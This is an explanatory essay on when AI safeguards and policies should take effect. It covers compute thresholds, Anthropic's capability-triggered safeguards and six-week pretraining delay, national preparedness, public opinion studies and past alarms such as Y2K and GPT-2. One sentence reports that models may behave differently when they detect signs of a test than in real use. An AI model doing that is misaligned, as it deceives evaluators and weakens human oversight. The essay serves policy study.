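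A major advantage of this measure is that a company can calculate it from its plans before the model exists, earlier than anyone could test the model's abilities. It also costs little to calculate and is fairly hard to dispute, unlike a judgment that a model is "dangerous".

Lawmakers who set a computing threshold are in effect choosing an approximate date when it will first apply to a model. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold each year. At that rate, a threshold ten times higher than today's largest training run would first apply to a model in 17 to 20 months. If growth slows, that date will come later, even if models keep getting more dangerous for other reasons.

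One such reason is the computing done when people use a model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers let models use more computing power on intermediate steps before answering. This has produced particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science, without requiring a larger training run.

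For the invented model, producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹ in total. A short answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the model works through a million tokens before answering, the total is 2 × 10¹⁷, a thousand times as much. The model may then solve problems it couldn't solve before, but its training total is still 9 × 10²⁴, so the law treats it the same way.

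Counting the computing from use toward the threshold wouldn't help much. Even the long answer would add only one fifty-millionth of 10²⁵ operations, and adding up the computing for all users' answers would mostly measure how popular the model is.

Qiao and colleagues avoid the problem by defining frontier AI by its capabilities and setting no fixed threshold for training compute. The boundary also shifts with a system's tools and permissions. This definition describes the danger better, but a developer can't use it to work out months ahead whether a rule will apply. Training compute is probably most useful for choosing which models to put through expensive tests, and the results can then be used to decide what happens next.

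### Tests that trigger safeguards

Many AI companies have promised to add specific safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks containing such promises in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. One well-documented example is how Anthropic applied its Responsible Scaling Policy to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic has since revised the policy, but the case shows how a capability threshold works from start to finish.

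1. **The threshold.** The policy described an ability in advance. A model would cross the line if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. **The tests.** Before release, Anthropic put technical questions to the model, had outside experts probe it, and compared how well people planned such a project with and without its help.
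3. **The decision.** The results didn't establish that Opus 4 had crossed the line. But Anthropic could no longer rule it out, as it had for every earlier model, and decided to apply the stricter safeguards as a precaution.
4. **The safeguards.** The stricter level, called ASL-3, has two parts. One makes misuse harder, mainly through software that checks conversations and blocks dangerous answers. The other makes theft of the model harder, for instance by limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems.
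5. **The next line.** Anthropic also checked whether the model needed the level above, ASL-4, and concluded that it didn't.

The third step matters most for timing. A rule that required proof would have taken effect later, perhaps after someone had already misused the model. Anthropic acted once it could not exclude the danger, which is sensible when acting late does far more harm than acting early, as in the readiness formula. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 for the same reason.

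A company can also decide when its own model comes out, which a government usually can't. If the safeguards take three months longer than planned, the company can hold the model back for three months. This stops working if a competitor releases an equally capable model in the meantime. It also depends on the company keeping its promise when the delay is expensive, and Bengio and colleagues note that most of these commitments are still voluntary. A government can step in where a company won't, as the United States did with an export-control order in June 2026, but it needs access to the model or its test results to know when to act.

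Reassuring test results are becoming less reliable, because models may behave differently when they detect signs of a test than they would in real use.

### Waiting for measured effects

Some hazards can't be tested in a laboratory. A test can show whether a model writes good legal summaries, but not how many paralegals will lose their jobs as a result. Sarma and colleagues therefore tie security rules to demonstrated capability and labour policy to measured economic effects, such as job losses and changes in wages and productivity.

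Government testers need access to a model before release, because one that helps design a pathogen is a concern before anyone can buy it. Sarma and colleagues add that a new ability isn't always a new danger, because attackers face practical barriers that a test may leave out. A capability test would give too many false alarms about employment. Models were passing professional exams years before any large effect on jobs, and a government that had started funding mass retraining then would have had few people to retrain.

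American unemployment insurance already has a trigger based on a measured effect. Workers who have used up their normal benefits can claim for up to 13 more weeks if the share of insured workers claiming benefits in their state averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least a fifth higher than in the same period of the previous two years. Congress doesn't have to vote on each extension. The trigger works because the offices, records and funding are already in place.

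Sarma and colleagues also want support systems for AI job losses to be in place before the losses happen, because these systems take years to set up. They warn that this approach assumes disruption will unfold over years. If AI quickly automates a wide range of office work, retraining may fail even with enough training places, because there may be no comparable jobs to retrain for.

A trigger for AI job losses would also need to include hiring of young workers. A graduate who has never had a job can't normally claim unemployment insurance, so companies could stop hiring beginners altogether without moving the 5% figure.

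Sarma and colleagues advise against making all such triggers automatic, because AI has already reached many milestones that would once have seemed remarkable without prompting dramatic policy changes. It passed professional exams, beat tests that were supposed to last for years and spread to consumers very fast. They think thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about what a result means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

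This history is weaker evidence against automatic triggers than it first appears, because no government had promised to do anything when an AI passed a bar exam. The lack of action suggests that milestones alone don't change policy, but it is not much evidence about commitments that people make beforehand. Extended unemployment benefits are such a commitment, and they have taken effect many times. The better argument against automatic triggers is that circumstances change. Unemployment has meant roughly the same thing for decades, while an AI test can become useless within two years.

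RAND's alternative is a trigger that starts a review. For example, once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or automates more than half of AI research, officials would have to reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress. This leaves room for judgment but delays the response until the review is finished. If dangerous abilities could emerge within the next few years, as Sarma and colleagues think possible, yearly reviews would be too slow. An automatic trigger seems better where the harm could spread in days and the response, such as temporarily restricting access to a model, is easy to undo. A review seems better for measures that are hard to reverse, such as a new tax or a licensing system.

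### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's latest schedule change did not exactly follow any of these four methods. In November 2026, the company postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. Anthropic had decided to require better alignment (roughly, that a model reliably does what its developers intend) and better protection against theft. No safety incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

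The timing thus depends on when the safeguards are ready. Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect of such a delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every 17 days of delay, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

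The effect is so small largely because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods on smaller models and use what they learn when the large training run begins. Other companies also continue their work.

According to the same model, a waiting period would cause more delay relative to its length. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes rules to stop AI from improving itself too quickly, including one that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, applied to each successive model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The longer wait would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

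Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Researchers would keep using the previous model during each wait, and that model would be only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement doesn't show that the model is right.

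These figures measure only how much later dangerous AI arrives because of Anthropic's delay, but the company's stated purpose was to improve its safeguards before training a stronger model. If better protection against theft takes six weeks to install, the delay removes six weeks in which a thief could have stolen that model before the protection was in place. This benefit could be large even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later, or close to nothing if the work needs a year.

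Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how long the safety work needs. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and point out that a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants AI companies to pause research soon while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Careful pacing by a few American companies might work if a year is enough, but if the work takes ten years, six-week delays are far too short and are mainly useful as practice for longer ones.

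### How ready governments are to respond

A trigger is useful only if someone can act on it. Qiao and colleagues assessed how well 24 countries were prepared for risks from advanced AI at the end of August 2026, using public information and 22 indicators. For each indicator they judged whether a country had "relatively stable arrangements". The approximate shares for some of the abilities that matter most for timing were:

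| Ability | Share of the 24 countries with stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring signs of risk | Two-thirds |
| Setting and updating standards | Two-thirds |
| Testing AI systems by trying to break them | Under 40% |
| Responding to incidents and recovering from them | 40% |
| Sharing warnings and holding exercises across borders | Under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | One-quarter |
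| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | One-fifth |

About 16 of the countries can monitor signs of risk, but only about ten have stable arrangements for responding to an incident. At least six or so could therefore detect a hazard without being well prepared to respond. Only about five can reliably control how companies deploy AI systems, the step that most capability thresholds lead to. In most of the sampled countries, adopting a stricter threshold now would do little more than provide an earlier warning.

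The 13 high-income countries scored well above the other 11 on overall preparedness, with stronger safety research and specialised public bodies. The three lower-middle- and low-income countries did about as well overall as the eight upper-middle-income ones, but three countries are too few to support a general conclusion.

Qiao and colleagues chose countries for the assessment partly because public information was available, and they say the results don't extend to other countries. Governments that publish less could look less prepared than they are, particularly in security, where much of the work is secret. Others may look more prepared than they would be in an emergency. The sample includes France, Germany and Italy, which rely on the European standards bodies that missed two deadlines in a row.

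## Why public and political reactions do not follow the horizon

Even a government with good forecasts and trained staff needs voters and politicians to support acting on time, and their support often has little to do with when a hazard is expected. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski et al., 2026) found that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Yet *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that AI ranked behind war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in a June 2025 survey that asked about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States, to rank important problems.

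Professional forecasters have biases too, but they are trying to get the date right, while voters and politicians usually have other concerns.

### Three psychological explanations

One common explanation is that people value a benefit less the longer they have to wait for it. Jacobs and Matthews (2012) tested this with a public opinion experiment in *Why do citizens discount the future?*. An earlier version of the work, *Does Timing Matter?*, describes a hypothetical reform of Social Security, the American state pension, with costs and benefits at different times. Support for the reform fell as the benefits moved further into the future.

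Impatience explained little of the fall. It came mostly from doubts that the policy would work as promised over a long period, or that later politicians would stick to it. This is encouraging for anyone planning ahead, because a government can do little about impatience, but it can address these doubts by explaining how a measure works or by protecting a fund from being spent on other things.

People's concern for the future can also change. *Valuing the Future* (Gazmararian, 2024) compared new parents with otherwise similar people and found that having a child raised support for climate action by 4.3 percentage points. Longer time horizons seem to explain part of the increase.

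A second explanation is the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Trippenbach and colleagues cite online searches as evidence that this affects views of AI. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent scientists and executives warned of extinction in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

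People may search for a topic without supporting a law about it, though. Research on natural disasters suggests that even a frightening personal experience may not change what people want from government. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, who found that a lack of disaster experience did not explain opposition to preparedness spending. Opponents more often lacked information about its advantages, or misunderstood them.

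A third explanation comes from construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones. According to the theory, people would think of AI job losses expected in 2060 as "automation", but would picture missed rent payments if the losses were expected next year. If the theory explains public indifference, people should worry more when they hear that the losses are close.

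Members of the public expect AI's effects at different times. In the Swedish survey *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), about a third of respondents expected AI to cause mass unemployment, and similar shares expected it to damage democracy or become uncontrollable. Many thought human-level or uncontrollable AI was more than 20 years away. But a survey like this can't show whether people worry less about a danger because it seems distant, since people who aren't worried about it may also say it's far off.

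### Telling people a date

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups to test the effect of forecast dates. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group got no date.

Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and rated their confidence in those estimates. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies, including a universal basic income, limits on automation, and money for retraining. According to the abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* on UC Merced's website (2025), nearer dates generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for these three policies. Taken together,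 the three groups given a date were more concerned about unemployment than the group given no date, but no more supportive of the policies.

Only the 2060 group was significantly more worried than the group without a date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) calls the combined increase "modest" and reports the researchers' suggestion that 2060 seemed more believable than an imminent disruption. The result doesn't mean that a distant date is more frightening than a near one, because two groups can be almost equally worried even when only one differs significantly from the control group.

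The study was also too small to detect small effects reliably. If the groups were equal, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, two groups of that size have to differ by nearly 6 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect on policy support, but it could easily have missed one as small as the 4.3 points in the study of new parents.

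A more basic difficulty is that reading a date barely changed participants' own estimates of when automation would come, so the experiment is little evidence of what they would want if they really expected to lose their jobs in two years. Those who doubted the 2026 date were right to, since AI has had no large effect on overall employment so far. Menon and Zhang did show that a campaign can't count on gaining support just by announcing an earlier date.

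### Why politicians do too much or too little

Public opinion is only part of the explanation, because politicians may react badly even when they understand the forecast. *Policy overreaction* (Maor, 2012) starts from overconfidence to explain why governments do too much or act too soon. On that account, a minister who trusts a first impression too much may pass a sweeping law after a single incident.

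In *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, Maor (2019) argues that disproportionate reactions are often intentional, mostly when leaders are vulnerable to voters. A leader may over-react to please the public or to look tough, particularly on issues where it is easy to claim credit. Leaders may also under-react to avoid blame, which can lead to a deliberate over-reaction later.

A government could protect too little before an attack and restrict too much after it, even if its forecast never changes. Suppose officials expect AI-assisted attacks on hospitals within three years. A minister who orders expensive security work now will get complaints about the cost, while one who waits can say that nobody was sure. After the first serious attack, the same minister may want to show resolve by banning a whole class of software, which would restrict hospitals more than necessary.

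Maor's account is plausible but hard to test on AI, because a sensible delay and a cowardly one can look the same from outside. A minister may have good reason to delay, since waiting for better evidence can have option value. A policy that changes as an election approaches, while the technical evidence stays the same, would be a sign of a political motive.

Maor's *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (2019) adds that over-reaction is partly a matter of interpretation, because it depends on perceived costs and benefits as well as objective ones. A law that prevents little harm may still calm people, and its supporters will count that as a benefit.

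### Why preparation wins fewer votes than relief

Natural disasters offer better data on what voters reward. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004, adjusting for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election year.

When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. By one estimate, it took about $27,000 in relief to win one extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and hurricane planning, brought no detectable gain in votes. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million a year it spent on preparedness.

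Preparedness nevertheless saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that raising preparedness spending by 1% over two presidential terms cost $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next term by $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. The figure rises to about $15 if later savings are included, after allowing for interest and for defences wearing out. This is an average for past projects, so the next dollar would probably save somewhat less if governments had already chosen the most urgent work.

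The study's tests gave little support to simple short-sightedness, although its title calls voters "myopic". Spending in the last year before an election and spending over three years had similar effects on voters, but the last year's spending should have had a larger effect if voters cared only about recent events. Voters also did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. The clearest pattern was that they rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not relief that helped everyone, such as clearing debris.

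If the same pattern holds for AI, paying workers who lose their jobs will win more votes than funding a laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities. That would be true whether the hazard were two years away or twenty, so an earlier forecast wouldn't solve the problem.

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute the conclusion that voters don't want prevention. Of the 2,932 American adults they surveyed in 2021, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. A smaller survey in 2023 found a similar preference, so the pandemic probably doesn't explain this result.

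Participants also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points when the money went to prevention and by 1.5 points when it went to relief. Referendum results gave the survey some support. Voters approved 82% of state referendums on disaster preparedness from 1990 to 2022, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. But there were only 11 preparedness referendums, so one more defeat would have put their approval rate slightly below 75%.

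The two studies can be reconciled because Gilens and colleagues told participants exactly what each governor had done. In a real election, voters see the relief trucks on television but rarely hear about a flood that a dam prevented. Politicians may also misread voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research finding that state legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness.

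For AI, this suggests that governments could win some credit for preparing if they made the results visible, for example by publishing what testers found before a model came out. It would still be hard to claim credit for preventing an attack, because nobody can be sure that it would have happened without the preparation.

### Do long-term warnings distract from present harms?

If attention is scarce, warnings about a distant catastrophe might take it away from harms that AI is already causing. The "safety" and "ethics" camps have long argued about this. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* took a side in an editorial called *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, quotes the editorial's claim that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating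 the industry".

The philosopher Huw Price replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. On this view, people who want to dismiss the danger of extinction need much stronger evidence than people who want to investigate it.

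Price's principle is a good reason to study the danger, but studying it may still harm other work. He accepts that money and time are limited and recommends planning for near and distant risks together.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based organisation that investigates automated decision-making, made a more detailed case in a 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. In it, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously but object to one way of calculating them. If every possible future person counts, a 1% chance of saving a trillion of them is worth ten billion lives, which is more than everyone alive today. A biased benefits system will always seem unimportant by comparison.

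That objection is strong against anyone who sets priorities by such sums alone, but weaker against people who expect a catastrophe soon, because they don't need to count future generations. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive now amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. The argument then depends on whether 1% is a reasonable estimate. Müller and Spielkamp also doubt that estimate, since such figures come from polling experts about something unprecedented.

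*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether the warnings distract people. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI threatening humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

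Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
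|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. Participants in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

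The best evidence for distraction is the 0.42-point fall in the May experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. It deserves some weight, but the larger June experiment found a small change in the opposite direction. In the University of Zurich's own account, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Emma Hoes cautiously concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

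However, participants didn't have to choose between the two dangers in the main ratings. They could give both nine out of ten, but newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time. The experiments also measured opinions after a few minutes of reading, whereas critics mostly worry about how years of coverage affect people in power.

### What happened to budgets, laws and lobbying

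Müller and Spielkamp offer some evidence about how foundations divide their grants and which bills legislators drop, neither of which a survey of the public can show. They report that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. They also describe a fellowship it funded that placed someone in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, before Heinrich became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

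These facts show that people worried about long-term risks had money and access, but not that either took away from work on present harms. The $336 million might otherwise have gone to malaria nets rather than to research on biased algorithms. To show that the warnings were a distraction, someone would need evidence that funders or officials moved resources from present harms to long-term risks, or that work on present harms grew more slowly than it would have without the warnings.

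American legislation gives little sign that interest in present harms has collapsed. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. The bills covered deepfakes and biased decisions as well as AI systems that escape control. Lawmakers might have passed even more laws on present harms without the talk of extinction, but this record doesn't fit the simple claim that doomsday warnings crowd out everything else.

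The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses but not those for general-purpose models. None of the official reasons for the delay concerned long-term risks, and the same amendment banned nudification apps, which cause harm now. The delay therefore seems to be weak evidence that concern about long-term risks distracts policymakers from present harms, although it looks like such a case at first.

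Some political fights affect both present and future harms. In *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, Herbosch (2026) examines the AI Act and a proposed American moratorium on AI regulation, and argues that regulators don't have to choose between addressing present and future AI. A broad moratorium would block rules against biased hiring software along with rules against runaway systems, so it would set back people concerned with either kind of harm.

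There is less evidence on lobbying. Trippenbach and colleagues report that opponents of AI regulation have set up several Super PACs, American political committees that can raise unlimited money, to help elect sympathetic legislators. This fits poorly with the idea that the industry relies mainly on fear of extinction to avoid rules, but companies can use more than one tactic and don't all want the same thing.

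Warnings about the distant future could even help pass laws about present hazards. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares more than a decade of news coverage of AI and nuclear energy and suggests that coverage of any kind tends to go with more regulation. The post calls its conclusions educated guesses, and new products may cause both the coverage and the regulation, so the pattern is weak evidence that coverage leads to regulation.

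### Which messages move people

Campaigners face the same question because they need to know which dangers to talk about. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times.

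Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and those about existential risk ranked last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 put them fourth out of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to dangers that feel concrete and immediate. Their results fit "concrete" better than "immediate". Inequality and mental health are present concerns but scored poorly, while weapons of mass destruction scored better despite being a more remote danger for most people. One weak message about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health average, which shows how much a theme's score can depend on three sentences.

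The method only compares the messages with each other, so one would come last even if all 18 were persuasive. Choosing a message in a survey also takes much less effort than calling a legislator. The researchers work for organisations that campaign, advise campaigns or seek to influence policy, so an independent repeat would be useful, although a group that takes extinction seriously had no obvious motive to find that warnings about it perform badly.

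People can be concerned even when the score is low. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people worry about losing control of AI. In their own five-country survey, a similar share, 57%, worry about its effect on jobs. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people accept the danger without seeing what they could do about it.

The proposed strategy is to use support built on everyday concerns to win broader rules on AI. This might work for measures that serve both purposes, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents. It is less promising where the remedies differ. Parents angry about chatbots may get age limits, which would not stop thieves from stealing a powerful model. Even jobs, the most popular theme, may produce less political pressure than its score suggests, because people in the focus groups often saw retraining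 as their own responsibility and rarely connected the threat to political action.

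## Election deepfakes and GPT-2: alarms judged too early

When a government acts on a warning and the harm has not come, critics usually call the warning a false alarm. They may be right, but the harm may also come later, or people may have acted in time to prevent it.

The year 2000 computer bug is the standard example. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent years on repairs that, by most estimates, cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Very few important systems failed on 1 January 2000. Many people decided that the danger had been invented, while the programmers who had fixed the code thought their repairs had prevented the failures.

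We can't observe what would have happened without the repairs made in 1999, but two comparisons help. Countries that did much less, such as Italy and South Korea, also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. However, they may have had less old software to fix, and they could install corrected programs that other countries had paid for. Failures in systems that nobody fixed show that the bug was real, even if the response was larger than necessary. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and about 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

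Similar comparisons can be made for other alarms:

| Why the harm is missing | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The warning was wrong | No harm even where nobody responded, and none as the technology improves and spreads |
| The warning was early | Little harm at first, then more as the technology improves or spreads |
| People prevented the harm | Harm in places, or through tools, that had no protection |
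| The warning named the wrong mechanism | Related harm that arrives by a different route |

Whether the response was an over-reaction is a separate matter, because that depends on the harm people could reasonably expect when they acted.

### Four genuine false alarms out of 88

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 health and environmental scares that someone had called false alarms. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

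Only four of the 88 cases qualified. In about a third, the risk was real, as with acid rain, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that no regulator had acted on, cases where critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or cases where the remedy would have created a new danger.

The four false alarms are about 5% of the 88 cases, but that figure doesn't show how often precautions prove unnecessary. The cases are accusations drawn largely from a few critical books and articles, and some of the unsettled ones may turn out to be false alarms too. If we count only the four false alarms and the roughly 30 real risks, the share is about one in eight.

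The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of precautionary regulation, attacked the review in an article for the Cambridge Network. It objected that the 67% confidence level was a subjective judgment and that the "unsettled" category included mobile phones and genetically modified crops. It also listed the MMR vaccine in that category, although Hansen and Tickner treat the MMR scare as an alarm that no regulator acted on. The MMR case shows a weakness in the criteria, because the false alarm did damage without any regulation. Vaccination rates in the UK fell because parents were frightened.

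The article's point about asbestos is even stronger. Asbestos is dangerous, but the rules require householders to treat old ceiling boards that contain very little of it like the truly hazardous kind. Hansen and Tickner asked whether each danger existed, but a response can be excessive even when the danger is real. Their review is therefore good evidence that people are often too quick to call a warning false, but much weaker evidence that over-reaction is rare.

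One of the four, the American swine flu programme of 1976, also shows that a false alarm is not always an over-reaction. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu strain similar to the one from 1918, and one died. The government set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated, and some of them died or suffered because of the vaccine.

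The 1968 flu pandemic had killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. If a vaccine could prevent half the financial cost of another such pandemic, it was worth spending $135 million on it as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 7%, leaving aside the lives the vaccine would save and the injuries it would cause. Every new flu strain then known to scientists had been followed by a major epidemic, so a chance above 7% was easy to defend.

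Starting the injections is harder to defend than making the vaccine. One government adviser suggested stockpiling it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Officials thought, with some reason, that distribution would then take too long. In the 1957 pandemic, only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the massive outbreaks. But by October 1976, when the injections began, no outbreak had followed the one at Fort Dix, which was a good reason to reconsider.

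### GPT-2 and the nine-month delay

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, but released only a small version. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the company's fear that people might use the full model "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI also wanted to start a discussion about when researchers should withhold their work.

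OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. According to its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the gaps between releases allowed time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew.

Outside researchers found that GPT-2 could deceive people. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes a Cornell University study in which 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the better samples, as a propagandist would. In OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the largest model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the next largest scored 6.72, so holding back the largest made little difference. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute also showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce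 propaganda for four ideologies.

GPT-2's text was difficult to detect. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of it, which isn't enough for automatic use. If 100 of 10,000 posts are synthetic and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind, it will catch 95 synthetic posts and wrongly flag 495 genuine ones, so about five in six flagged posts will be genuine. OpenAI thought a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more.

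Despite this, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no instances of it. The company acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat, and thought misuse would become more likely as such models became more reliable and coherent.

The delay gave little protection because other people could build the same model. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times as large. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, planned to publish a copy in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind after talking to the company and others.

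Withholding the full model also did little harm. Researchers waited nine months for it, and many complained that they couldn't check OpenAI's work in the meantime. CSET reports that many also saw the announcement as a deliberate attempt to create hype, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the delay as practice. He told MIT Technology Review that if researchers ever build AGI, they will need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that someone has to create them. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had released a similar model in stages, applauded the intention but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted".

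Etzioni's judgment seems about right. A delay, unlike a release, can be undone, so waiting nine months to learn more was proportionate. The warning was early for GPT-2, and the delay can't explain the lack of harm, because no flood of propaganda followed the full release either. The publicity was less proportionate and may have made later warnings less credible, since sceptics still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm.

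### What the 2024 elections were supposed to look like

Around half the world's population could vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024. In early 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned that the 2024 elections "could be unlike anything we have seen before", a prediction he repeats in *Should we worry more about short-term AI risk or long-term AI risk?*. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk and said AI was amplifying it.

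These warnings described a fairly specific mechanism. AI would make convincing fakes so cheap to produce that they would flood the internet, and voters would either believe them or stop believing anything.

The best-known fake came in January 2024, when up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received a call that used a copy of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the recording took 20 minutes and cost $1 to make. The call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

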